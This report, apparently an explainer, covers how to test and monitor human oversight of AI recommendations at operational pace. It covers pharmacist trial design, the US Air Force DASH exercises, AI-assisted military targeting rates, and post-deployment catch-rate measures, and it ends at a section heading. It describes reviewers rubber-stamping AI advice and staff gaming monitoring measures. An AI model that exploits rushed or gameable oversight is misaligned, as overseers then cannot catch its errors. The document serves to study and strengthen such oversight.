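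Swaroop and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice puzzles (44 of 207 in the first experiment) or who answered at least three puzzles in under 3 seconds each. This makes sense for anonymous online workers, some of whom only want the payment. But a pharmacist who clicks through orders in 2 seconds may do the same at work, and excluding that pharmacist from the trial would make the system look safer than it is.

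The online participants earned $7, and the best performer in each condition got another $3. A bonus like this replaces a professional's usual reasons for being careful. Hospital staff rarely earn more for being accurate, and some have targets for speed, so the evaluator should pay participants for their time and copy the workplace's targets. It also helps to promise that managers won't see individual results, since people may otherwise check much more carefully than they normally do.

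### Choose the cases

The best source of wrong advice is the AI's own errors. If the AI is wrong on 5% of orders, testing it on 10,000 stored orders will yield about 500 errors. The evaluator should choose from these at random, because the most striking errors are probably the easiest to catch. The experts who decide the right answer for each order shouldn't see the AI's recommendation, since it could influence them too.

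Seeded errors are useful for dangerous mistakes that are too rare to appear among the 500, such as a tenfold overdose. The FDA likewise wants tests to cover rare situations where an error could cause serious harm. Seeded errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they probably were in the student-prediction experiment, so the evaluator should report them separately and leave them out of the estimate of d.

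If the AI is wrong on 5 of every 100 orders, as in real use, the other 95 don't test whether the pharmacist catches its errors. Trials usually raise the share of wrong advice, perhaps to 20%, but participants may notice and become more suspicious. Something like this seems to have happened in the mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which half of the women had cancer but the radiologists weren't told. Even without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and raised many more false alarms than the original radiologists, who had found 61% in ordinary screening.

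Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for flagging an image. Other differences could have contributed, since the original radiologists knew the women's symptoms and biopsy history, and their decisions affected real patients. The study also raised the share of cancers, not the share of wrong advice. Still, people who see an AI fail one time in five could easily react similarly, catching more of its errors and overriding more of its correct advice. Both d and f would then be too high. These two changes partly cancel out in the joint error, so the total could look right even though the trial overstated how many errors people catch.

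An extra group can test whether vigilance changes when wrong advice is rarer. Suppose another 20 pharmacists work at 16 seconds with wrong advice on only 5% of orders. They would see about 150 wrong recommendations between them, and the difference between their catch rate and the main group's would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The comparison would detect a large change in vigilance but could easily miss a small one.

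### The laboratory effect

People can also perform differently because they know they are being tested. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared the decisions of nine experienced radiologists in the clinic with their later decisions on the same mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, where their results also varied less from reader to reader.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that readers scored higher in the test than in the clinic. Ten expert readers each reread, with no time limit, 200 mammograms they had reported in the clinic. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their test and clinic decisions agreed at 0.72 to 0.73 when they had the patient's older images and 0.69 when they didn't. A separate group who read one set of images twice under identical test conditions reached only 0.77, so much of the disagreement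 was probably ordinary inconsistency.

The higher test scores may have little to do with the laboratory. Soh and colleagues designed the sets so that about half of the cancers were ones the reader had missed in the clinic, although some sets had fewer because missed cancers were rare. A reader who normally finds most cancers will tend to score better the second time on a set with so many past misses, even under identical conditions.

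An evaluator can't assume that test results are always better or always worse than clinical results. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* suggests some reasons why they differ. Its five readers recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases when they had no target recall rate, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice. They knew that no patient would be affected, may have expected more cancers than usual, and had no clinical histories or older images.

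The evaluator can remove some of these differences by running the trial at people's usual workstations with the full patient record. The unaided group at 24 seconds is also a check on the trial, because it does the pharmacists' current job at the current pace. If this group gets 3% of orders wrong or late and the audit found 6%, the trial is probably making people more careful, and the joint error is likely too low as well.

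### Work out how many cases and people to include

The margin of error for a catch rate d, measured on n wrong recommendations, is roughly

1.96 × √[d(1 − d)/n]

When the AI's advice is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, people have 50 chances to catch an error. If they catch 60% of the errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. Raising the share of wrong advice to 20% gives 200 chances and narrows the margin to about 7 points.

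This formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A careful pharmacist catches many errors and a careless one few. To correct for this, the evaluator divides n by

1 + (m − 1)q

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees and q measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). Suppose q is 0.05. If ten people see 20 wrong recommendations each, the 200 chances are worth only about 103 independent ones, and the margin grows from 7 points to 9.5. If forty people see five each, they are worth about 167 and the margin is 7.4 points. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving the same people more cases. A pilot or an earlier study can supply a value for q.

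Decisions about the same case are also alike. If every pharmacist sees the same 30 errors, a few very easy ones can raise the whole catch rate. Giving each pharmacist a different random selection from the 500 natural errors largely avoids this.

### Analyse the results

These are invented results for 80 pharmacists, 20 at each pace, with wrong advice on 20% of orders:

| Time limit | Orders an hour (team of three) | Wrong advice corrected in time | Right advice overridden or late | Joint error | Upper 95% limit | Error without AI |
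|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 180 | 185 of 240 (77%) | 12 of 960 (1.3%) | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 24 seconds | 300 | 256 of 400 (64%) | 24 of 1,600 (1.5%) | 3.2% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| 16 seconds | 450 | 318 of 600 (53%) | 48 of 2,400 (2.0%) | 4.3% | 5.1% | 8.5% |
| 8 seconds | 900 | 384 of 1,200 (32%) | 144 of 4,800 (3.0%) | 6.3% | 7.2% | 14.0% |

The error columns are weighted to the AI's real error rate of 5%. At 16 seconds, 11% of the decisions in the trial were wrong or late, but the rate was that high only because the evaluator had raised the share of wrong advice. With the measured rates and e at 0.05, the joint error formula gives 0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.3%. The unaided results need the same weighting, because the orders the AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too.

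A checking curve with a ceiling D of about 0.85 and a k of about 0.06 per second passes within a percentage point of all four catch rates. A wrong curve could also fit four points this closely, so the evaluator should use this one only for times between 8 and 40 seconds.

The uncertainty in the joint error comes from all three rates:

Var(E) ≈ e²Var(d) + (1 − e)²Var(f) + (1 − d − f)²Var(e)

Var is the variance of each estimate, after correcting for repeated cases per person. The upper limit is the joint error plus 1.96 times the square root of Var(E). The limits in the table assume a q of 0.05 for wrong advice and 0.01 for right advice, and an e measured on 10,000 stored orders. These limits are slightly optimistic because each group has only 20 people. The bootstrap is safer, and it requires the evaluator to repeat the calculation many times on random samples of whole participants.

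At 16 seconds, about four fifths of the variance in the estimated joint error comes from f, even though the trial measured f on four times as many decisions as d. This is because 95% of real orders come with correct advice, so a small error in estimating f has a large effect on the joint error. Raising the share of wrong advice in the trial far above 20% would make the estimate of the catch rate more precise but the estimate of joint error less precise. Given the rates at 16 seconds, the estimate of joint error is most precise when about 16% of the advice is wrong.

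To find the highest acceptable throughput, the evaluator starts at the slowest pace and moves to faster ones, stopping at the first whose upper limit exceeds the ceiling. The AI passes at 180 and 300 orders an hour but fails at 450, where the upper limit of 5.1% exceeds the 5% ceiling. Because the evaluator stops at the first failure, testing several paces doesn't require a stricter limit. The hospital can therefore use the AI at today's volume but has not shown that the AI can handle the planned volume.

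The best estimate of joint error at 450 orders is 4.3%, which is below the ceiling, so the failure doesn't prove that the AI is unsafe at that pace. If that is the true rate, a trial with 20 pharmacists has about a 40% chance of passing, and one with about 60 has an 80% chance. The evaluator can't keep adding pharmacists until the trial passes, because that makes a false pass more likely. The hospital needs a new trial, or an extension that the original protocol allowed for.

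Interpolating between the tested times suggests the AI would pass at about 17 seconds, or roughly 420 orders an hour. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve and on f changing steadily between 16 and 24 seconds, so the hospital should test the 17-second pace before adopting it.

The results at 8 seconds show why the trial needs both comparisons. The pharmacists made less than half as many errors with the AI as without it, but accepting every recommendation would have reduced their error rate further, to 5.0%. Their checking therefore added more errors than it prevented. How to fix this depends on how many of the 144 failures that occurred when the AI's advice was right were late responses. If most were, the hospital might gain more from changing what happens when time runs out than from more training.

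### What official guidance says about time limits

The FDA's human factors guidance requires test conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use, but it doesn't require a time limit. The agency treats speed as a meaningful measure only if it matters clinically, as with a defibrillator, and says that manufacturers should not time tasks unless they have defined them in advance as time-critical. A manufacturer that wants to limit checking time should therefore define the check as time-critical in the protocol. The FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft protocol for comment, so they can settle this before paying for the trial.

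*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for studies of a medical AI's first small-scale use in live care. It covers the setting, when in the workflow people use the AI, how they were trained, how often they agree with it and how they improve with practice. None of its 27 items covers how long users had for each decision. Comparison groups are optional, partly because early studies are usually too small to show a difference. Vasey and colleagues stress that the checklist is a minimum standard for reporting and isn't meant to guide how researchers run a study.

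A new item on checking time would help only if researchers reported it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, which on average reported 30.3% of the checklist's AI-specific items and 84.7% of its generic ones. Some of the studies predate the checklist, so this is better evidence of a gap in reporting than of researchers ignoring the advice.

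The oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system. According to the European Commission's summary, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions. The article sets no minimum time for checking and does not explicitly require a timed test, but a busy shift is arguably part of the context of use, in which case an untimed test would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

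### Centaur evaluations

The protocol has much in common with "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues for using them more in machine learning research, to steer developers towards AI that helps people rather than replacing them. The hospital only wants to find out whether one system is safe at one pace.

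Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, describes three required parts: the human participants, the interface and the scoring rule. It writes the team's performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time, and f is a function rather than the rate of wrongful override. The recommended comparisons are the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and both together, f(K, L). These are the same three comparisons as in the pharmacy trial, which keeps K fixed and varies L.

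The proposal also recommends reporting how much performance improves with each extra minute of human time. In the pharmacy trial, going from 8 to 16 seconds lowers the joint error by about 0.25 percentage points per second, while going from 24 to 40 lowers it by about 0.06. An extra second therefore reduces the error about four times as much in the faster range, which is useful when deciding whether to hire another pharmacist.

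But a total time budget can hide the effects of tempo, because L is the same for a pharmacist who has at most 16 seconds for each of 150 orders as for one who can divide 40 minutes among them. A centaur evaluation meant to predict performance at work would have to specify deadlines and arrival rates as part of the interface. The Stanford group is still preparing its own evaluations, but *CentaurEval* (2025) already compares people alone, AI alone and both together on programming tasks.

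### Cost and realism

Trials with people cost far more than offline scoring. The 80 pharmacists in the example, plus 20 to check the effect of the raised error rate, would need about 280 hours in total for practice and sessions. Few hospitals have 100 pharmacists to spare, so a vendor or a group of hospitals would have to organise it. But at 450 orders an hour, each extra percentage point of joint error adds 4.5 wrong or late decisions an hour, or 1,260 over 280 hours of operation. A hospital that can't run the full trial could test only the 16- and 8-second limits. It would lose most of the checking curve but could still test its claim.

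Not every version of a system needs a timed trial. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the AI alone for basic screening, using simulated users while developers improve the design, and saving real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. It also suggests that researchers share test platforms to spread the cost.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for a timed trial. *CentaurBench* replaces the human worker with a weaker AI model that receives written help from the model under test. This makes it easy to compare many assistants, but a model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or skip a check because the phone is ringing. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue and cognitive biases. A developer could use tests with simulated users to discard a confusing display, but not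 to decide how many seconds a pharmacist needs.

The other common objection is that no trial is fully realistic, since no patient suffers if a participant makes a mistake. Live studies aren't fully realistic either, because, as the FDA notes, their participants usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. The FDA recommends simulated testing before any test in actual use. That order also makes sense here, because showing a pharmacist additional wrong advice about a real patient could cause harm.

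A lack of realism matters less when comparing two systems or two paces than when estimating an exact error rate, provided it affects both about equally. It may affect two paces differently, because people who know they are being tested can take extra care when they have 40 seconds but have little time to do so in 8. The trial could then exaggerate the harm from hurrying. Comparing the trial's unaided results with audits of quiet and busy hours would show whether this is happening.

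## Judging a published speed test: military decision support

People who have to judge an AI system can rarely run a trial like the pharmacists'. They usually have only a short article by the system's developer or user, reporting that it is faster than people and just as accurate. The US Air Force published two such articles about its 2025 exercises, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They give enough detail for a reader to ask who the exercise compared, what counted as an error, who checked the AI's output and how much time the checkers had.

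### DASH 2: 6,000 options in an hour

In DASH 2, AI tools recommended which available weapon system to use against an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched battle management crews work without AI, then built tools to help them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

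That is one solution every 0.6 seconds, and a person who read each one for 30 seconds would need 50 hours. But a crew needs only one good answer to each problem, and the time an officer has to check each option depends mostly on how many the software shows. An officer with an hour for 20 problems has three minutes per problem. If the software shows its best three options, the officer has up to a minute for each. If it shows all 300, the officer has 0.6 seconds for each or, more likely, ignores nearly all of them. With only three options on display, though, the officer can't easily tell whether the option ranked fourth was better. Henley does not report how many options the operators saw.

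The article describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no figure for the software or for humans. This is a claim about offline accuracy. The only accuracy figures concern one tool. Apparently 70% of its recommendations were valid, and the organisers think a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

If they are right, one fault caused more than two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. This weakens the argument that more options make a good decision more likely. If three options each have an independent 70% chance of being valid, at least one is valid 97% of the time, but the chance stays at 70% if a shared fault makes either all three invalid or none. A shared fault can also make checking faster, because an operator who has spotted it once can quickly reject similar recommendations.

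The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using AI on speed, quantity and quality, which is the right comparison for estimating the tools' benefit. Air Force Research Laboratory researchers also collected data on performance, workload and how people worked with the tools. Henley reports their conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre of the process, but gives no joint error or catch rate.

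### DASH 3: plans in under a minute

In DASH 3, in autumn 2025, the tools had to produce courses of action, which are plans for a sequence of military actions. A plan for a bomber, for example, might cover its route, refuelling and protection from air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. Henley also reports that AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

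These figures compare an AI working alone with people working alone. American, Canadian and British operators also used the tools during the exercise, but the article contains no score for operators and AI together.

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the winner after the test tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose six equally good tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time and judges score 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores will be about 93% on average. Luck is probably only part of the explanation. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the exercise, said that the company behind the best tool had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time for a plan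 presumably excludes this work, which a headquarters in a real crisis would have to do itself or do without.

The 48% figure is also hard to apply elsewhere. Ohlund's team chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and put the operators under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. They received the same briefing of about 20 pages as the AI, but forgot or misremembered parts of it. The software's better memory is a real advantage, but experienced staff working on familiar problems would probably have done better than 48%.

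Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains how the Air Force decided whether a plan was viable, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from AI. A viable plan may still be a poor one. If the judges rejected human plans for missing details that software fills in automatically, the gap between the human and AI results would overstate the difference in military judgment.

The organisers monitored the AI's output for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant content, and saw none. The strength of this evidence depends on how many plans they examined and how carefully. If they examined 100 plans and would have noticed every hallucination, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. If they would have noticed only half, the limit would be about 6%. Breaking Defense notes that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests, and a reviewer in a hurry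 is more likely to miss those than an obvious invention.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy comparison reported | AI alone and people alone, without figures | Best AI alone (97%) and people alone (48%) |
| What counted as an error | An invalid recommendation, not defined further | A plan that was not viable and tactically valid, not defined further |
| Who checked the AI's output | Operators used the tools, but their catch rate is not reported | Organisers watched for hallucinations, and the operators' catch rate is not reported |
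| Checking time for each output | Not reported | Not reported |

The published results therefore don't establish how often people caught the AI's errors at the pace of either exercise. Operators did notice some faults, and First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the AI's output in DASH 3 as "about 80% solutions". Her remark suggests people were reading the plans critically, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught.

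### The organisers' case for the results

Ohlund presents the tools as a way to give commanders more options while people still make the final decisions. Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to see the AI's plans as a solid starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Scoring the AI alone is reasonable for an early exercise meant to show which tools are worth developing.

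The AI's speed could also make checking easier. If a commander can wait 19 minutes for a plan and the AI delivers one in a minute, staff have 18 minutes to check it. That is far longer than the seconds people had in most of the timed experiments.

If the DASH 3 scores held in real use, accepting every AI plan unchecked would leave 3% invalid, compared with 52% for people working alone. To do as badly with the AI as without it, staff would have to replace about half of its valid plans with invalid ones. By the rule given earlier, checking would bring the error rate below 3% only if staff were more than 32 times as likely to correct an invalid plan as to spoil a valid one.

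This defence depends on the 18 minutes and the 97%, and neither is certain to hold in real use. The organisers value the time saved because it lets commanders act sooner, so staff will probably not have the full 18 minutes. If a commander wants a new plan every two minutes, staff have at most a minute to check each one. Accuracy may also fall when nobody has prepared the data. If only 70% of plans were valid, as with one tool's recommendations in DASH 2, checking would increase the number of valid plans as long as staff were more than 2.3 times as likely to correct an invalid plan as to spoil a valid one.

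A later DASH exercise could test this with little extra work. In DASH 3, the organisers introduced weather problems, such as closed airfields, by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. They could use the same method to seed errors in some of the AI's plans, such as a refuelling stop at a closed airfield. Giving operators one minute to check some plans and ten minutes to check others would give two points on a checking curve.

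### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

In its guidance, the Pentagon already asks for much of what the DASH articles leave out. Its Chief Digital and AI Office publishes a framework for testing how people work with AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises that framework and adds further advice.

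The framework organizes 13 concepts around a model of military decisions in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. The guidebook's own advice on teams of people and machines gives less detail about how to run a test but more about how people reach their decisions.

| Subject | Human-systems framework | Guidebook's own advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the AI | Measure trust under different conditions and compare it with the system's performance | Include measures of automation bias and of unwarranted aversion to algorithms |
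| Pace and workload | Measure normal and abnormal workloads, and whether people understand the information during realistic spikes | Measure stress and workload, and record where the team directs its attention |
| Participants | For judging training, use representative personnel, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews | Study how people and machines interact as well as how each performs |
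| Results | Measure how the AI's explanations affect decisions and the mission | Establish whether decisions had valid reasons as well as good outcomes |

The framework's instruction to test during workload spikes comes closest to requiring a test at operational tempo. But its list of recommended measurements doesn't include how long people spend checking recommendations or what share of the wrong ones they correct. A tester could follow the list, report average trust and workload, and still not know how many errors reach the final decision.

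The framework considers trust well calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its performance. Checking only that the overall rates match can badly mislead a tester. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and two operators each accept 95% of its recommendations, so both match its accuracy. The first rejects exactly the wrong recommendations and replaces them with right decisions, so the joint error is zero. The second rejects 5% of the right recommendations, making those decisions wrong, and 5% of the wrong ones. The joint error is then 9.5%, even if every rejected wrong recommendation becomes a right decision. As with total accuracy, testers need to split reliance by whether the AI was right.

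The guidebook's advice to look beyond outcomes also helps here. An operator who accepts correct advice without reading it gets the same outcome as one who checks it, and a short test may contain too few AI errors to tell the two apart. Eye tracking or a log of which evidence each operator opened can help distinguish them. The guidebook warns that measures for human-machine teams are still developing, so testers will have to define some of their own.

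DASH followed parts of this guidance. Military operators took part, and the researchers in DASH 2 measured workload. The article on DASH 3 reports that operators' trust in the AI rose steadily, but under the framework the increase is good only if the AI deserved it. The guidebook is mainly for government teams testing systems that the Pentagon may buy, and an early experiment doesn't need to measure everything the guidebook lists.

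The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for later testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions, but finding people to do the tests may be the harder problem. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the defence secretary cut the staff of the office that issued the manual roughly in half in May 2025. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy then required it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A catch rate measured with an old model may not apply to a new one, and 30 days is very little time to recruit operators and run another trial.

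Kane and Chaudhry recommend that independent centres measure "operator scrutiny at operational tempo" and compare each system's accuracy with that of human analysts. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the two argue here that better testing would help the military adopt AI more widely.

### Why a targeting rate isn't a checking time

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds.

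Many people can check different targets at once, so the time available to check each target depends partly on the number of reviewers, as in the earlier capacity calculation, and may not be 86 seconds. The table assumes that one person checks each target and that each reviewer on duty has 50 usable minutes an hour.

| Rate of targets | Average gap | Checking time with 1 reviewer | With 10 reviewers | With 100 reviewers |
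|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 72 seconds | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |

The lower two rates also come from Kane and Chaudhry. They attribute the figure of 5,000 targets in a day to Project Maven, the programme behind the system. The other rate, 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, is a goal that intelligence officials have set.

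In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven had more than 50,000 users and let hundreds of people work on shared information at the same time. The statement doesn't give the number of reviewers, and some users may plan logistics or only read reports. On the first day, one person checking every target would have had 72 seconds for each, while 300 people sharing the work would have had six hours for each. That range is too wide to support a claim that the checks were either careful or rushed.

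Knowing the number of reviewers wouldn't answer the question either. US targeting doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. If a different person does each of these, ten reviewers have 12 minutes per target between them, or an average of four minutes for each step. Staff may also have checked some targets long before the war, which would leave more time for the rest. But if the AI proposed many targets that commanders rejected, people had to check more than 1,000 targets.

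The average also doesn't show changes in pace. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about one every four minutes, so the first day had nearly three times as many strikes as the average day. Stanley reports that the number of users grew fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. If recommendations grew as fast as data consumption, each user had about twice as many to handle. This is a rough guess, because data consumption is a poor measure of how many recommendations need checking.

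Stanley's speed claims need the same care. According to the statement, AI has cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These must refer to different parts of the process. Software that finds a target in seconds could still leave people hours to examine it, and neither claim is about how long a person spends doing so.

How much the human check matters depends on the AI's accuracy, and the public figures for that are old. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. At that accuracy, checking helps if people are more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong identification as to change a right one. This condition is far easier to meet than the one for the best planning tool in DASH 3. AI has improved enormously since 2024,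 so the current system may be much better. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody outside the programme can tell whether Maven has closed the gap with analysts.

A more direct estimate of checking time comes from the war in Gaza. According to a +972 Magazine investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry, human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Israel's Lavender system had flagged as a suspected militant. The system flagged some 37,000 people, and officers estimated that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how many of the errors reviewers caught. The earlier drone experiment with military officers can't be used to estimate this, because it didn't measure overreliance.

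### The congressional hearing and the Pentagon's position

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions. They apparently spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which is a body of the House of Representatives. The hearing's five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university.

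Two of the witnesses or their organisations had already published their views. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) argues that the scale of AI use in the Iran war will test how far civilians can be protected.

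No Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the military's case has to come from statements made elsewhere. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, and he listed "targeting cycles" among the technology's uses (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Stanley argued in May that Maven succeeded because its engineers worked beside military personnel and designed tools around how people make decisions under pressure. Admiral Cooper, quoted at the start, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

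The critics and the Pentagon are partly answering different questions. Cooper's promise is about who makes the decision, while the witnesses' warning is about whether that person can properly check the AI's recommendation, so both could be right. Stanley treats it as settled that the system works, citing the number of targets and the speed of the campaign. Those figures are good evidence that the system increases output, but they don't measure the joint error. The critics' warning fits the experiments in which people caught fewer errors when they had less time, although those experiments didn't measure what happened in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon could test the warning by running a timed exercise and publishing how often reviewers rejected wrong recommendations, without revealing anything about real targets.

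Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. An independent source could reveal errors that nobody could find by studying the AI's output for longer, and so could raise the checking curve's ceiling, D.

A case from 2003 shows why the ceiling matters. US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three crew members. Kane and Chaudhry report that a Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed. More time with the same display might not have helped much. But consulting another source takes time, so if the bill became law and no reviewers were added, they would have to approve fewer targets or rush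 each check.

### AI's part in the Minab school strike

A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry mention the strike in their discussion of rushed reviews, but they wrote in August that the evidence so far pointed to broader failures in the US targeting system, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than to a discrete error by AI.

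Their article is a commentary, not an investigation, so it can't rule out that AI contributed. It also gives no basis for citing the strike as evidence that AI chose the wrong target or that a reviewer had too little time to catch the AI's mistake. If a database wrongly lists a building as military, a reviewer who checks a recommendation against that database will probably approve it, whether an AI or an analyst made it. An evaluator could test for this by including cases in which the AI and the reviewer's usual sources have the same outdated information.

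Investigators may not always be able to tell what AI contributed to a strike. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not tell whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

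## Monitoring error after deployment and acting on it

A trial measures joint error once, but the workload, software and staff then change. Organisations often know only about the AI mistakes their reviewers catch. The number of caught mistakes is a poor guide to the total, because it can stay the same while the number of missed mistakes grows sixfold.

Suppose a team checks 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 5% are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors, or 30 out of 50. Volume then rises to 3,000 a week with the same error rate, reviewers have less time for each item, and the catch rate falls to 20%. The team still catches 30 errors a week but now misses 120 instead of 20. A manager who tracks the weekly number of caught errors sees no change, and if the manager divides that number by volume, it falls from 3% of recommendations to 1%, which looks as if the AI has improved.

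Naito writes the errors an organisation observes as Vpd and the ones it doesn't as Vp(1 − d), where V is volume, p is the AI's error rate (e in the joint error formula) and d is the catch rate. It follows that

missed errors = caught errors × (1 − d)/d

With 30 caught errors, this gives 20 missed errors if d is 0.6 and 120 if d is 0.2. The organisation can't tell which value is right from the list of caught errors, so it has to measure d separately.

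Reviewers' confidence is no substitute for monitoring errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

### Four measures and how people can game them

Seeded errors measure d most directly. The software occasionally replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one, records what the reviewer does, and reveals the change before the decision takes effect, so that the reviewer can decide again with the original recommendation. With 100 seeded errors a month and a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a month's results would clearly show a fall to 20% but not a fall to 55%.

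Seeded errors don't measure wrongful override, and they may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they probably were in the student-prediction experiment. Staff can game the test by learning to recognise seeded errors or by warning each other, and managers can game it by choosing easy errors. Seeding errors into real work is too dangerous when a decision takes effect immediately, as in some emergencies.

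The second measure is a random sample of finished decisions, which experts re-examine without a time limit and without seeing the AI's advice or the first reviewer's decision. It directly measures the wrong decisions in joint error, including wrongful overrides, while the event log records which decisions were late. If 4% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 2 points. Re-examining them takes 20 hours at three minutes each. The sample will usually miss rare disasters, since a mistake that happens once in 2,000 decisions has an 18% chance of appearing among 400. It also misses errors caused by a source that both the experts and the first reviewer rely on, such as an outdated database. A manager can make the results look better by sampling quiet hours or asking close colleagues to re-examine each other's work.

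The event log already records review time per item, so the data is available the same day. It is most useful as an alarm. If the trial tested 16 seconds per item and the median in the busiest hour is now 9, the trial's result no longer applies to that hour. Review time doesn't show whether anyone was checking, and reviewers who know about the target can leave an item open while they do something else.

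The fourth measure compares how often people override the AI with how often the AI is wrong. If people override 1% of recommendations and the AI is wrong on 5%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. In general, d can't exceed the override rate divided by e. This is a quick way to detect rubber-stamping, but an override rate that matches e is weak evidence that people are catching the errors, as the example of the two operators who each accepted 95% of an AI's recommendations shows. The comparison also needs an up-to-date value of e, which the random sample can supply. If managers set a target for overrides, staff can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

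Each measure can expose faults in the others. Suppose the team with 3,000 recommendations catches 20 of 100 seeded errors. Its true catch rate is then probably between 12% and 28%. If it also catches 30 of the AI's own errors, it has probably missed about 80 to 215 others, with a best estimate of 120. If that estimate is right, a random sample of 400 decisions should contain about 16 of the missed errors. If the experts find 30 in the sample, the seeded errors are probably too easy or the AI's error rate has risen.

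### False threats in airport X-ray images

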